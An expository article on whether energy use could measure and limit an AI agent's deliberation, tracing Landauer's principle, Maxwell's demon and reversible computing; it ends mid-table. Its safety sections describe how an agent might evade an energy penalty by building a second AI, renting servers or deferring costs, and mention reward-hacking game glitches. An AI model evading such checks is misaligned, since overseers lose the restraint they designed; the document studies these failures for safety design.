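# Energy and thermodynamic cost as a measure of an agent's computation

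## What it means to measure and limit an agent's thinking by energy

The thermodynamics of computation is the branch of physics that studies how much energy a computer must spend, whatever its design. It matters to AI safety researchers because penalizing an artificial agent for the energy it uses might limit how much it deliberates, if energy use tracks how much the agent has computed. An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and deliberation is the computation it does to find, evaluate and compare possible actions before it acts.

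Suppose a designer wants an agent to stop searching for better plans at some point. One option is to build the stopping into the agent's objective by subtracting a charge for energy:

U = (task value) − λE

The agent maximizes U, which is the task value minus an energy penalty, λE. E is the energy the agent uses, in joules, and λ is the penalty per joule, in units of task value. Suppose the task value is the probability of success, which runs from 0 to 1, and λ is one millionth per joule. Raising the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009 to the task value, so it justifies using at most 900 joules. The whole task justifies using at most a million joules, about 0.28 kilowatt-hours, because an agent that expects to use more would score higher by doing nothing. This limit exists only because the task value has a maximum. An agent that earns a point for every paperclip, with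 no upper limit, will keep using energy as long as each joule adds more than λ to the task value.

### Why a designer would want an agent to stop

The designer wants mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching for the most extreme solution. LessWrong, a discussion site much used by AI safety researchers, illustrates this in its entry *Mild optimization* with an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, but a strict maximizer keeps going even if a second pink car earns it nothing. It can never be quite certain that the first car is pink, and it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in a system that is told to make only 1000 paperclips and then uses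 every resource it has to make sure that the count is right and that its sensors had no faults.

The extra effort is harmful when the objective is slightly wrong, as most written objectives are, because a more powerful search is more likely to find plans that score well but that nobody wanted. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a learning system that plays video games for points, discovers glitches that yield very high scores, and stops playing the game as its programmers intended. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues on similar grounds for limiting how far developers optimize general-purpose systems, for instance by stopping the optimization early to leave a safety margin.

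A threshold on results does not provide the missing restraint. An agent told to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success may still pick an extreme plan, since extreme plans also meet the threshold. An instruction to keep side effects small does not provide it either because, according to LessWrong, an agent could follow the instruction by trying as hard as possible to reduce them to zero. An energy penalty differs from both because it penalizes the search for a plan.

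*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) uses an imaginary slot machine to show how such a penalty makes an agent stop searching. For a fee c, the machine prints a ticket with a random number between 0 and 1. The player may buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one, which pays its number. If the best ticket so far is x, the next one beats it with probability 1 − x, and by (1 − x)/2 on average when it does, so the expected gain from one more ticket is (1 − x)²/2. The player should stop once that is less than c, which happens when x exceeds 1 − √(2c). At a fee of 0.02 the stopping point is 0.8, which takes five tickets on average to reach; at 0.005 it is 0.9, which takes ten. A player who maximizes expected payoff minus fees therefore settles for a good enough ticket. The tickets stand for plans, and c for λ times the energy of evaluating one plan.

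To limit a real agent's thinking, a designer needs a quantity to measure, and Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was "not yet clear how to measure optimization". Energy is an attractive candidate because it is a physical quantity that an ordinary meter can measure, so the designer need not first decide which of a program's operations count as thought. Every working computer also uses energy. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. However, a meter on a car-painting robot also records the energy used to move the paint gun, and Kinniment expects it to be hard in practice to separate the energy used in deciding from the energy used in carrying out the decision.

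### Energy held, drawn, released and used up

Energy is conserved, so strictly speaking computers don't consume it. The E in the penalty could stand for the energy held in the machine, the energy it draws from its supply, the heat it releases, or the free energy it uses up. These can differ greatly for the same computation.

The energy held in a machine is the energy in its charges, fields and moving parts at a given moment, and it limits how fast the machine can compute. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives from quantum mechanics that a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One joule allows about 6 × 10³³ operations per second. The machine doesn't have to dissipate this energy to use it. Lloyd describes a logic gate that takes energy from a battery, uses it to perform an operation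 and then returns it. *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, by Charles Bennett and Rolf Landauer (Scientific American, 1985), describes a mechanical version. A ball rolls into a split pipe and pushes the halves apart against springs, which works a switch. The ball loses energy to the springs on the way in and recovers it on the way out.

An electricity meter records the energy a machine draws from the supply. Over any period, this equals the heat the machine releases, plus any increase in its stored energy, plus any energy that leaves it as mechanical work or signals. A charging laptop stores most of the energy it draws, while a laptop running on its battery computes without drawing anything from the wall. Over weeks these differences become negligible, and in ordinary electronics practically all the energy drawn ends as heat. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*,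 explains that this is because, although a designer could in principle save the energy in an electrical pulse and reuse it, it is easier to let the pulse die away and form the next one from new energy, just as it is easier to stop a car with brakes than to store its motion in a flywheel.

The heat a process releases can differ from the energy it loses, and explaining why requires entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. The entropy of a distribution, in bits, is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy is a property of the distribution rather than the coin, so a fair coin flipped and hidden under a cup has 1 bit of entropy for a person who has not looked and none for a person who has.

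Physicists apply the same sum to the microscopic states of matter. Multiplying the number of bits by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), gives entropy in joules per kelvin. When heat Q flows into surroundings at absolute temperature T, their entropy rises by Q/T. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings cannot fall except by chance fluctuations, so not all of the system's energy is available for work. The available part is the free energy, F = (total energy) − TS, where S is the system's entropy. Some writers call the corresponding resource negentropy.

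Bub, in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, describes a case in which work raises a gas's free energy without raising its energy. A box at temperature T contains a gas of one molecule, which may be in either half. A piston slowly pushes the molecule into the left half. This takes work of kT ln 2, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, which is also the Landauer limit in the physics of computer memory. The molecule's energy depends only on the temperature, so the gas's energy is unchanged and all the work has left the box as heat. But the gas has 1 bit less entropy and therefore kT ln 2 more free energy. If the piston now moves back slowly, the molecule pushes it out, takes in heat from the surroundings and returns all the work. Physicists call such a process thermodynamically reversible. A fast push takes more than kT ln 2, and, as Condon and colleagues stress, no way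 of letting the piston out afterwards recovers all of it.

The table sets these cases beside an ideal battery and an electrical pulse.

| Process | Change in energy held | Energy drawn | Heat released | Free energy used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging an ideal battery with energy W | +W | W | 0 | 0 |
| Slow compression of the one-molecule gas | 0 | kT ln 2 | kT ln 2 | 0 |
| Fast compression, which takes work W | 0 | W | W | W − kT ln 2 |
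| A pulse of energy W that dies away in a chip | 0 | W | W | W |

A designer who adds an energy penalty λE to an objective has to decide whether E means energy drawn, heat released or free energy used up. A meter at the plug measures the energy drawn, and measurements of the cooling system would give the heat. No instrument directly measures the free energy used up, because that depends on how much of the work someone could still recover. It may still be the better quantity to penalize. A reader commenting on Kinniment's post proposed penalizing the use of negentropy instead of energy or computing time, arguing that the system would then be "genuinely bounded".

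### Operations that lose their inputs

Computing changes entropy when it discards information. In the 1961 paper *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, Landauer introduced the distinction between logically reversible and irreversible devices, calling a device logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely define its inputs. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is logically reversible because its output determines its input. AND returns 1 only if both of its input bits are 1. It is logically irreversible because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

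Entropy measures how much information is lost. Two random, independent input bits have 2 bits of entropy in total. Their AND is 1 a quarter of the time, so it has 0.81 bits of entropy, and a gate that replaces the inputs with this output discards 1.19 bits. A gate that keeps both inputs and writes the output on a blank line computes the same AND but discards nothing, so it is logically reversible. Whether a computation discards information therefore depends on how the machine carries it out, not only on which function it computes.

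A process can be logically reversible without being thermodynamically reversible, and vice versa. The slow piston moves the molecule to the left half wherever it started, which is logically irreversible, but it does so in a thermodynamically reversible way. Condon and colleagues use the same example to make this point.

### Four tests for a measure of deliberation

An energy penalty limits deliberation only as well as energy measures it. Any quantity that a designer might charge for, energy included, should pass four tests:

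1. No computation is free.
2. More computation costs more.
3. The same computation costs about the same on different machines.
4. The agent cannot move the cost to where nobody counts it.

A measure might work on every machine built so far and still fail on one that the laws of physics allow. Taylor and colleagues reject safeguards that work only until a system discovers some fact or thinks of some strategy. By that standard, success on existing hardware is provisional, though it may be enough for an agent that cannot choose or redesign its own hardware.

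The slot machine example shows why no computation should be free. If tickets are free, the player never has a reason to stop short of a perfect 1. A small fee is enough to create a stopping point, but it has to apply to every ticket. Likewise, if the measure misses some kind of computation, an agent that maximizes U will tend to shift its search to that kind.

A fixed charge does not restrain search, because an extra step does not increase it. Suppose the casino charges 0.1 for entry and then gives tickets away. A player who has paid the entrance fee faces the same choice as if entry had been free, and keeps printing tickets. Penalizing an AI for the length of its final answer would not restrain its search either, since a short answer can follow a long search or none.

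Comparisons between machines matter because the designer has to fix λ in advance. Bennett explains that reasonable models of a computer can generally simulate one another in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the original number, so whether a problem is roughly easy or hard does not depend on the model. A measure of deliberation should be similarly stable. A known, constant ratio between two machines is harmless because the designer can adjust λ to match, but a ratio that changes after λ is set causes problems. If a new machine evaluates plans using a ten-thousandth of the energy, the fee in the slot machine falls from 0.02 to 0.000002, the stopping point rises from 0.8 to 0.998, and the average player buys 500 tickets instead of five.

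The evasion that writers on mild optimization worry about most is shifting the work to another system. LessWrong describes an AI that builds a second AI to do the hard searching. Building it may take the first AI little effort, so a penalty on that effort would be small even though the result is far from mild. Counting processor steps has the same weakness, because the count can be exact for one machine and still miss the servers that the agent rents elsewhere. Widening the count is difficult too. Kinniment points out that it is hard to write a rule that holds an agent responsible for the thinking it delegates but not for all the thinking that humans will do in the future.

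A computation's energy use can be shifted to a later time as well as to another place, and physicists who study computers have had to guard against this in their own accounting. A circuit that leaves its intermediate results in memory appears to use less energy than it does, because clearing that memory before the next run also takes energy. Condon and colleagues therefore count only circuits that compute cleanly, meaning that every wire not carrying the output is back at 0 when the computation ends.

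## Maxwell's demon and Landauer's principle (1867–1982)

Long before electronic computers existed, a thought experiment about heat led physicists to ask how much energy observing and deciding require. In *Limitation of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a passage from his 1871 textbook *Theory of Heat*, Maxwell imagined a vessel of air at uniform temperature, divided by a wall with a small hole. A being that can follow individual molecules opens and closes the hole so that only fast molecules pass from side A to side B and only slow ones pass back. B heats up and A cools down, although nobody has done any work. An engine could run on the temperature difference and extract unlimited work from the heat of the air, which the second law forbids. Maxwell had described the idea in a letter to the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait in December 1867, and the being soon became known as Maxwell's demon.

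The demon is a simple agent. It observes a molecule, chooses whether to open the hole, and acts on the choice. If the second law holds, some part of this routine must increase entropy, and physicists disagreed for more than a century about which part.

Bennett (1987), in *Demons, Engines and the Second Law*, recounts Marian Smoluchowski's 1912 explanation of why a miniature trapdoor on a spring cannot do the demon's sorting. Molecules from the right push the door open and molecules from the left push it shut, so gas should collect on the left without anything having to observe the molecules. But the spring must be weak enough for a single molecule to open the door, so collisions also make it jiggle at random. While it is open, molecules pass both ways, and when it swings shut it knocks molecules back to the right as often as others push in from there. Smoluchowski thought such a device might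 still work if an intelligent being operated it.

### Szilard's one-molecule engine

The physicist Leo Szilard (1929) argued in *On the Decrease of Entropy in a Thermodynamic System* that a lifeless device could replace the intelligent being. The device only has to make one quantity, such as the position of a lever, depend on where a molecule is, and then hold that value after the molecule has moved. Szilard called this a measurement. The paper appeared seven years after he had finished the work, according to Still in *To Work is to Think*.

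Szilard's engine is a cylinder containing a single molecule, with surroundings at temperature T. In Bennett's slightly modified version it has a piston at each end and works in six steps:

1. The demon lowers a thin partition into the middle, which traps the molecule in one half. This takes negligible work.
2. The demon finds out which half the molecule is in and records "left" or "right" in a blank memory.
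3. The demon pushes in the piston on the empty side until it touches the partition. This takes no work because there is nothing to compress.
4. The demon removes the partition, and the molecule starts to strike the piston.
5. The molecule slowly drives the piston back to its original position. It takes in heat from the surroundings to replace the energy it gives up.
6. The demon clears its memory, ready for the next cycle.

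The work comes from step 5. A gas of one molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v. Adding up the work as the volume grows from V/2 to V gives

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2

This expansion is the reverse of slowly compressing a one-molecule gas, except that no work was done to compress the gas beforehand. The partition confined the molecule to one half, and the demon only had to find out which half.

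Szilard also considered an off-centre partition, which shows how the work depends on what the demon learns. Suppose nine tenths of the volume lies to the left. Nine times in ten the molecule is there, and its expansion yields only kT ln(10/9), or 0.105 kT. One time in ten it is in the smaller part and yields kT ln 10, or 2.303 kT. The average is 0.325 kT, which is kT times the entropy of the measurement's result in natural units (the number of bits multiplied by ln 2). This is less than half the kT ln 2 that a centred partition yields, because the demon could mostly have guessed the result.

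Szilard assumed that the second law holds. When the partition is in the middle, the expansion lowers the entropy of the surroundings by k ln 2 per cycle, so something else in the cycle must raise it by at least as much. He attributed the increase to the measurement.

### The view that measurement costs energy

Other physicists developed this into the general principle that anyone who finds out which of n equally likely cases is true must produce at least k ln n of entropy. In *Exorcist XIV*, a critical history of the subject, the philosophers of physics Earman and Norton (1999) find an early version of the principle in John von Neumann's work of 1932.

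Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor supported the principle in the early 1950s by asking how a demon could see. It cannot use the glow already inside the vessel. At a uniform temperature, dark objects reflect less light than shiny ones but emit exactly enough extra to make up the difference, so everything looks equally bright. Bennett compares this to looking into a kiln, where the pots almost vanish in an even orange glow. The demon therefore needs a torch hotter than the gas, and a photon (a packet of light) from the torch must have enough energy to stand out against the background glow. When the demon detects the photon, that energy becomes heat, which creates more entropy than the demon can remove from the gas.

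Brillouin also argued that more reliable measurements require more energy, about kT ln(1/η) for a measurement with error probability η. An error rate of one in a thousand would require 6.9 kT, and one in a million would require 13.8 kT. Von Neumann applied the same reasoning to computers. In a 1949 lecture, which Bennett quotes, he put the minimum energy at kT ln 2 "per elementary act of information", which included every two-way decision and every transmission of a bit. If he had been right, energy would have been a nearly ideal measure of deliberation, because every comparison an agent makes would require at least that much.

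The evidence was thin, however. Earman and Norton point out that the torch examples are suggestive but don't prove a general result, because they show only that certain ways of seeing a molecule dissipate a lot of energy. Landauer had complained in 1961 that these arguments never properly defined measurement, and he argued that two systems can influence each other without dissipating any energy.

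### Landauer's argument

Landauer, who worked at IBM, studied the energy a computer uses when it operates on its memory. He modeled a bit as a particle in a landscape with two valleys separated by a hill. The particle represents 0 in the left valley and 1 in the right. The operation he studied, "restore to one", must leave the particle in the right valley wherever it started. This operation is an erasure that resets the bit to 1 instead of 0.

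An operator who knows which valley the particle is in can get it to the right-hand one with no net use of energy. If the particle is already there, the operator leaves it alone. If it is on the left, the operator pushes it up the hill and recovers the energy by slowing it on the way down. But these are two different procedures, and a computer normally applies the same one whatever the data. Landauer showed that without friction, no single push works for both starting positions. Frictionless motion can run backwards, and in reverse the particle would have to start from one state on the right and end up in two different places, which the laws of mechanics do not allow. With friction, a strong, slow push drives the particle to the right from either valley, and friction removes the excess energy.

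*Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2003) gives the modern version of the general argument, which replaces the particle with any memory and its surroundings. The exact physical state of the memory and surroundings together is a point in phase space, the space of all possible positions and momenta of their particles. Each logical state of the memory, such as 0 or 1, occupies its own region. Under the laws of mechanics, two different points never merge, and a set of points can change shape but not volume.

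Erasure moves every point in the 0 and 1 regions into the 0 region, which halves the number of states available to the memory. Because the total volume is unchanged, the surroundings must spread over at least twice as many states as before, so their entropy rises by at least k ln 2.

The same reasoning covers any operation. Let S_before and S_after be the entropy of the memory's logical state, in natural units, before and after the operation. Preserving volume keeps the entropy of memory and surroundings together constant. The entropies of two parts always add up to at least the entropy of the whole, and to exactly that if the parts are independent, as the memory and its surroundings are at the start. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least k(S_before − S_after). Heat Q raises it by Q/T, so

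heat ≥ kT(S_before − S_after)

This simple form of Landauer's principle assumes that the physical states representing 0 and 1 have equal energy and equal internal entropy. Bennett adds that the entropy usually leaves as heat but can leave in other ways, such as by disordering the positions of nearby particles.

The minimum depends on the data. In natural units, a fair bit has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. A bit that is 0 with probability 0.9 has an entropy of 0.325, as does the result of the measurement with the off-centre partition. An AND gate with two random inputs reduces the entropy from 1.386 (2 bits) to 0.562 (0.81 bits).

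| Operation | Entropy before | Entropy after | Least heat | Least heat at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a fair bit | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 kT | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| Erasing a bit that is 0 with probability 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 kT | 1.35 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| Erasing a bit known to be 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND gate whose output overwrites two random inputs | 1.386 | 0.562 | 0.824 kT | 3.41 × 10⁻²¹ J |

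Landauer's paper describes a three-bit device that loses exactly as much information as this AND gate. The loss is 1.18 bits, rounded down, which corresponds to 0.82 kT of heat. The paper incorrectly gives the heat as 1.18 kT.

A procedure must be designed for the data to reach the lower figures. Bennett showed in 1982 that a machine that applies its standard erasure to a bit known to be 0 still releases kT ln 2 of heat, even though that bit needs no action. The minimum heat for an operation therefore depends partly on what the designer knew about the data in advance.

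Landauer's limit at 300 K is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per fair bit, so one kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) is enough to erase about 1.25 × 10²⁷ fair bits. A machine that erased a trillion bits per second at the limit would need about 40 million years to use that much energy.

### What Landauer concluded about computing

The principle applies only to operations that lose information. Landauer believed that useful computing requires such operations, and he gave three arguments. The first was that existing computers depend on them, so any machine with the same logical organization will too.

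The second concerned machines whose operations each take one or two bits as input. A logically reversible machine maps its possible states onto an equally large set of states, so each bit must end up as 1 in exactly half of them. The only functions of one or two bits that give 1 for exactly half of their inputs are copying, NOT, exclusive-or (which gives 1 when its inputs differ) and its negation, and no combination of these makes an AND.

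Landauer recognized that operations on three bits avoid that restriction. One example is an AND gate that keeps both inputs and writes its output to a third bit, initially 0. His third argument was that a machine built from such operations would be useless. It would need a new 0 for every AND, and its memory would fill with intermediate results. The designer would have to know in advance how many operations each program needs. Setting a long row of bits to 0 before the run is also an erasure, so the machine would only dissipate the energy when the program is loaded instead of when it runs.

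Landauer therefore expected heat "typically of the order of kT for each irreversible function", however slowly the machine ran. On that view, the minimum energy for a computation would be roughly proportional to its number of steps. An agent that evaluated ten times as many plans in the same way would have a minimum about ten times as high, and better hardware could reduce it only by running at a lower temperature. The minimum for each step would still depend on its data, as the table shows. But Landauer had dropped the premise behind this view by 1985, when he and Bennett wrote in Scientific American that irreversible gates and erasures are not essential to computing.

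His paper also examined how heat relates to speed and error, and here too the energy per step is not fixed. To switch the particle between valleys, a force tilts the landscape until the target valley is lower by an energy 2Δ, which becomes heat when the particle falls in. Thermal motion has to carry the particle over the hill, which takes a time

τ = τ₀ / cosh(Δ/kT)

where τ₀ is the time for which the bit would survive undisturbed. The ratio τ₀/τ is the largest number of switching operations that fit into the lifetime of the stored information. With 20 kT of heat per switch it is about 11,000, and with 40 kT it is about 240 million.

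This steep gain is specific to the first model. In a second model, with no hill, the particle stays in place only because it drifts slowly, and doubling the heat only doubles the switching speed. In both models, the designer also has to trade one kind of error for another, because fast switching makes the particle more likely to miss its target and slow switching gives other stored bits more time to decay. Two machines could therefore perform the same steps but release very different amounts of heat because one is faster or more reliable.

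Landauer thought that some of this heat was useful. Two signals that both represent a 1 can differ slightly because they arose in different ways, and without friction these differences would build up over many cycles until the machine failed. Friction removes them by letting each signal settle into a standard form.

### Bennett's answer to the demon

In 1982 Bennett used Landauer's principle to identify which step in the demon's routine must release heat. Measurement need not release heat if the memory starts blank, because recording "left" or "right" then merges no states. The memory changes to match the molecule, and the two possible situations remain distinct. Bennett's example of a detector is a tiny magnet that can point up or down. A strong sideways field removes its preference for either direction, so the slightest influence can tip it, and a weakly magnetic molecule in the right half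 of the cylinder tips it upwards. Slowly switching off the field then fixes the record. The more slowly this is done, the less heat it releases, with no lower limit above zero.

Only step 6, when the demon clears its memory, requires energy. The table shows the entropy of the molecule's position (which half it is in) and of the memory through one cycle with a central partition.

| Stage | Molecule | Memory | Both together | Net work gained |
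|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition in, memory blank | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Measurement made | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Gas expanded | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | kT ln 2 |
| Memory cleared | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 at best |

After the measurement, the memory and the molecule together have only 1 bit of entropy, because the memory always matches the side the molecule is on. After the expansion, the molecule can be anywhere in the box, and the memory holds a random bit that no longer shows where it is. Clearing that bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which is all the work the engine gained. The same balance holds for the off-centre partition. Its memory holds "left" with probability 0.9, so clearing it takes at least 0.325 kT, which is exactly the average work gained.

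Szilard had come close to this answer. To check his result, he had analysed an inanimate measuring device, a small body that ends up hot or cold depending on a pointer's position. In his calculation, entropy increases when the body returns to its original temperature. By then nobody knows whether the body is hot or cold, so nobody can choose the gradual warming or cooling that would avoid the increase. Bennett noticed this, and suggested in 2003 that Szilard cared less about which step increased entropy than about showing that some step must.

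*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes Bennett's explanation as widely accepted, but *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) criticizes it. Earman and Norton object that if the demon is subject to the second law, no separate principle is needed to stop it.

A demon with enough blank memory can postpone using energy to erase its records. It gains kT ln 2 per cycle until the memory is full. One gigabyte would hold eight billion one-bit measurements, which would yield about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at 300 K. An energy meter on the engine would show a gain over that period, even though the demon had been observing and acting throughout.

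A demon can also undo a measurement by running it backwards while the partition is still in place. The molecule has not changed sides, so the reversed process returns the memory to blank without erasing anything. The demon could measure the same molecule a million times this way, and the minimum heat released would still be zero.

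## Reversible computers, which avoid erasure at a price in time and memory (1973–1989)

Landauer had argued that a reversible machine would be useless because its memory would fill with intermediate results that it would eventually have to erase. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that a machine can clear these results without erasing them. Because the machine produced them from its input by known steps, it can remove them by running the same steps backwards, which computer scientists call uncomputing.

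Part of Bennett's idea was already in print. Frank and Ammer (2017) recount in *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* that in 1963 the mathematician Lecerf described a machine that runs a program forwards and then backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state but also destroys the answer. Lecerf was studying a question in logic and did not connect the machine with heat. Bennett, who did not know of this work, added the step of copying the answer into blank memory before running backwards.

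### Compute, copy, retrace

Bennett used Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a fixed list of rules. An ordinary Turing machine is logically irreversible because different rules can lead to the same situation. Bennett's reversible version has a working tape for the computation itself, a history tape and an output tape, and it runs in three stages:

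1. Compute. The machine follows the original program on the working tape. At each step it also writes the number of the rule it has just applied on the history tape.
2. Copy. The machine copies the answer onto the output tape. This merges no states because the output tape was blank.
3. Retrace. The machine undoes the first stage step by step. The last record on the history tape shows which rule to undo, and the machine clears each record as it goes.

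For example, a program can divide a number by eight by halving it three times, dropping any remainder each time. Halving this way loses information, because 22 could have come from 44 or 45. The reversible machine therefore records whether each number is odd or even before halving it. With 45 as the input, the tapes change as follows.

| Stage | Working tape | History tape | Output tape |
|---|---|---|---|
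| Start | 45 | blank | blank |
| Compute | 22 | odd | blank |
| | 11 | odd, even | blank |
| | 5 | odd, even, odd | blank |
| Copy | 5 | odd, even, odd | 5 |
| Retrace | 11 | odd, even | 5 |
| | 22 | odd | 5 |
| | 45 | blank | 5 |

To undo the last halving, the machine reads "odd", doubles 5 and adds 1. It can then clear the record without losing information, because the restored number, 11, is itself odd. If the record had been "even", the restored number would have been 10.

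An ordinary machine that replaces 45 with 5 discards three bits. If its inputs are random, it must release at least 3kT ln 2 of heat per division, or 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. The reversible machine discards nothing, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the heat it releases.

If the original program takes t steps and its output is l symbols long, Bennett's machine takes 4t + 4l + 5 steps, which is a modest amount of time. The factor of four in 4t arises because the machine splits each original step in two, one to read and write and the other to move the head, and performs both once forwards and once backwards.

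### The Toffoli gate

The same method works for circuits built from logic gates. Landauer had already noticed that an operation on three bits can contain an AND and still be reversible. *Reversible Computing* (Toffoli, 1980) based a general theory of reversible circuits on such an operation, now known as the Toffoli gate. It leaves its first two bits, a and b, unchanged and flips the third, c, if a and b are both 1.

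| a, b, c before | a, b, c after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Each of the eight combinations appears exactly once on the right, so the output determines the input. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits.

The final value of c is a AND b if c starts as 0, and NOT (a AND b), known as NAND, if c starts as 1. A circuit for any logical function can be built from NAND gates alone. When b is 1 and c starts as 0, the gate copies a into c.

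Circuits of Toffoli gates need bits with known values and produce unneeded intermediate results, which uncomputing also clears. To compute the AND of three bits x, y and z, one gate writes x AND y on a bit set to 0, and a second gate combines that result with z and writes the answer on another bit set to 0. Applying the first gate again returns the intermediate bit to 0. The circuit uses three gates instead of two and leaves only the three inputs and the answer.

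Toffoli concluded that an ideal circuit of this kind need not release any heat internally. When it exchanges data with ordinary circuits, the heat released at the boundary is at most proportional to the number of input and output lines, rather than to the number of gates as in a conventional computer.

### Computers driven by thermal motion

A logically reversible computer does not have to release heat for the reason Landauer gave, but something still has to move it from one state to the next. Edward Fredkin and Toffoli designed a machine that uses the motion of hard balls to do this. The balls enter a box at the positions where the input has a 1, bounce off fixed mirrors and one another, and leave at positions that give the output. If every collision is perfectly elastic, the balls keep all their energy and the machine computes at full speed without releasing heat.

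In the 1982 review, Bennett explains why such a machine would fail. Each collision between balls roughly doubles any error in their positions and speeds, so even an initial error of one part in 10¹⁵ would make the paths unpredictable after a few dozen collisions, and correcting the errors would release heat.

Bennett's alternative, the Brownian computer, uses random thermal motion instead of trying to exclude it. Its parts can jiggle freely, but they fit together so that any larger movement takes the machine to the next state of the computation or back to the previous one. Because the computation is logically reversible, its states form a single chain. Without a driving force, the machine is as likely to jump backwards as forwards, so reaching the end of a chain of t steps takes about t² jumps. A million-step computation needs about a trillion jumps.

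Even then, the machine soon wanders away from the final state, and over a long period it spends only about one part in t of its time there. Bennett wrote that this "does not deserve to be called a computation". Arranging the states so that each forward step releases a little energy w drives the machine forward. Forward jumps then outnumber backward ones by a factor of e^(w/kT). With w at about 0.1 kT, the machine makes 11 forward jumps for every 10 backward ones. The backward jumps do no harm, since later forward jumps make up for them.

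For small pushes, the computation's speed is proportional to w. The heat released per step is w, so a machine that runs at half the speed releases half as much heat for the same computation. The table gives approximate figures for a computation of a million steps.

| Push per step | Jumps needed | Heat released by the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kT | 20 million | 100,000 kT |
| 0.001 kT | 2 billion | 1,000 kT |
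| None | 1 trillion | 0 |

An ordinary machine that erased one bit per step at the Landauer limit would release 693,000 kT.

A single larger drop in energy at the last step holds the machine in its final state. With a push of 0.1 kT, a drop of 6.9 kT keeps it there 99% of the time, however long the computation was. The philosopher John Norton objects that resetting the machine also takes energy. *Harvesting Brownian Motion* (Doty, Kornerup and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine for generating random samples that needs neither a push nor a reset. The design roughly doubles the number of states so that an observer who waits long enough has a good chance of finding a finished sample. The wait is still proportional to t², and recording the sample still takes energy.

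The cell's machinery for copying genetic information is the closest thing in nature to a Brownian computer. RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA one unit at a time, sometimes steps backwards and removes the unit it has just added. In bacteria it copies about 30 units per second and releases about 20 kT of heat per unit, with less than one mistake in ten thousand. In a laboratory, a chemist could slow the enzyme and reduce the heat by changing the concentrations of its raw materials. With concentrations 10% above equilibrium, it would take 11 steps forward for every 10 back.

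Running slowly increases copying mistakes, because they accumulate with every jump, including the backward ones. Bennett estimates that an enzyme with an intrinsic error rate of one in ten thousand would make about one mistake per thousand units when dissipating 0.1 kT per step, and would get almost every unit wrong at 0.0001 kT. Better hardware can reduce the intrinsic rate, and no known law of thermodynamics limits how low it can go.

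The Brownian computer gives another explanation of why irreversible programs need more energy. Suppose it runs the halving program without keeping a history. From 5 it can slip back to 10 or 11, then to any number from 20 to 23, and then to any number from 40 to 47, although only one of these was the real input. After a thousand halvings, about 10³⁰¹ states could have led to the current one, and a machine with a weak push would wander among them. To keep it moving forward, the push at each halving has to exceed about kT ln 2, Landauer's figure.

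### What reversibility costs in memory

The main disadvantage of the 1973 machine is its history tape, which stores a record of every step. A program that runs for 10¹² steps in a memory of a million squares would need a million times as much space for its history as for the computation itself.

Bennett proposed dividing such a job into segments. After each segment, the machine saves a checkpoint (a complete copy of the working memory), then uncomputes that segment's history and reuses the tape. At the end, it copies the answer and uncomputes the checkpoints. For a job of t steps in a memory of s squares, the best segment length reduces temporary storage to 2√(ts) squares. In this example that is 2 billion squares instead of a trillion, but the computation takes twice as long.

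In 1989 Bennett developed this into a scheme that also uncomputes checkpoints along the way. Computer scientists describe it as a game with pebbles on a row of numbered positions. A pebble on position 3 means the machine holds a checkpoint of the program's state after three segments. The only rule, as given in *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* (Vitányi, 2005), is that the player may add or remove a pebble on a position only if the position before it has one. Position 0, the input, always counts as having one. The rule is needed because the machine can create a checkpoint only by computing from the previous one, and can uncompute it only by computing it again and cancelling the two identical copies.

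To reach position 4 and leave no other pebbles behind, the player makes nine moves.

| Move | Positions with pebbles afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 |
| Add 2 | 1, 2 |
| Remove 1 | 2 |
| Add 3 | 2, 3 |
| Add 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Remove 3 | 2, 4 |
| Add 1 | 1, 2, 4 |
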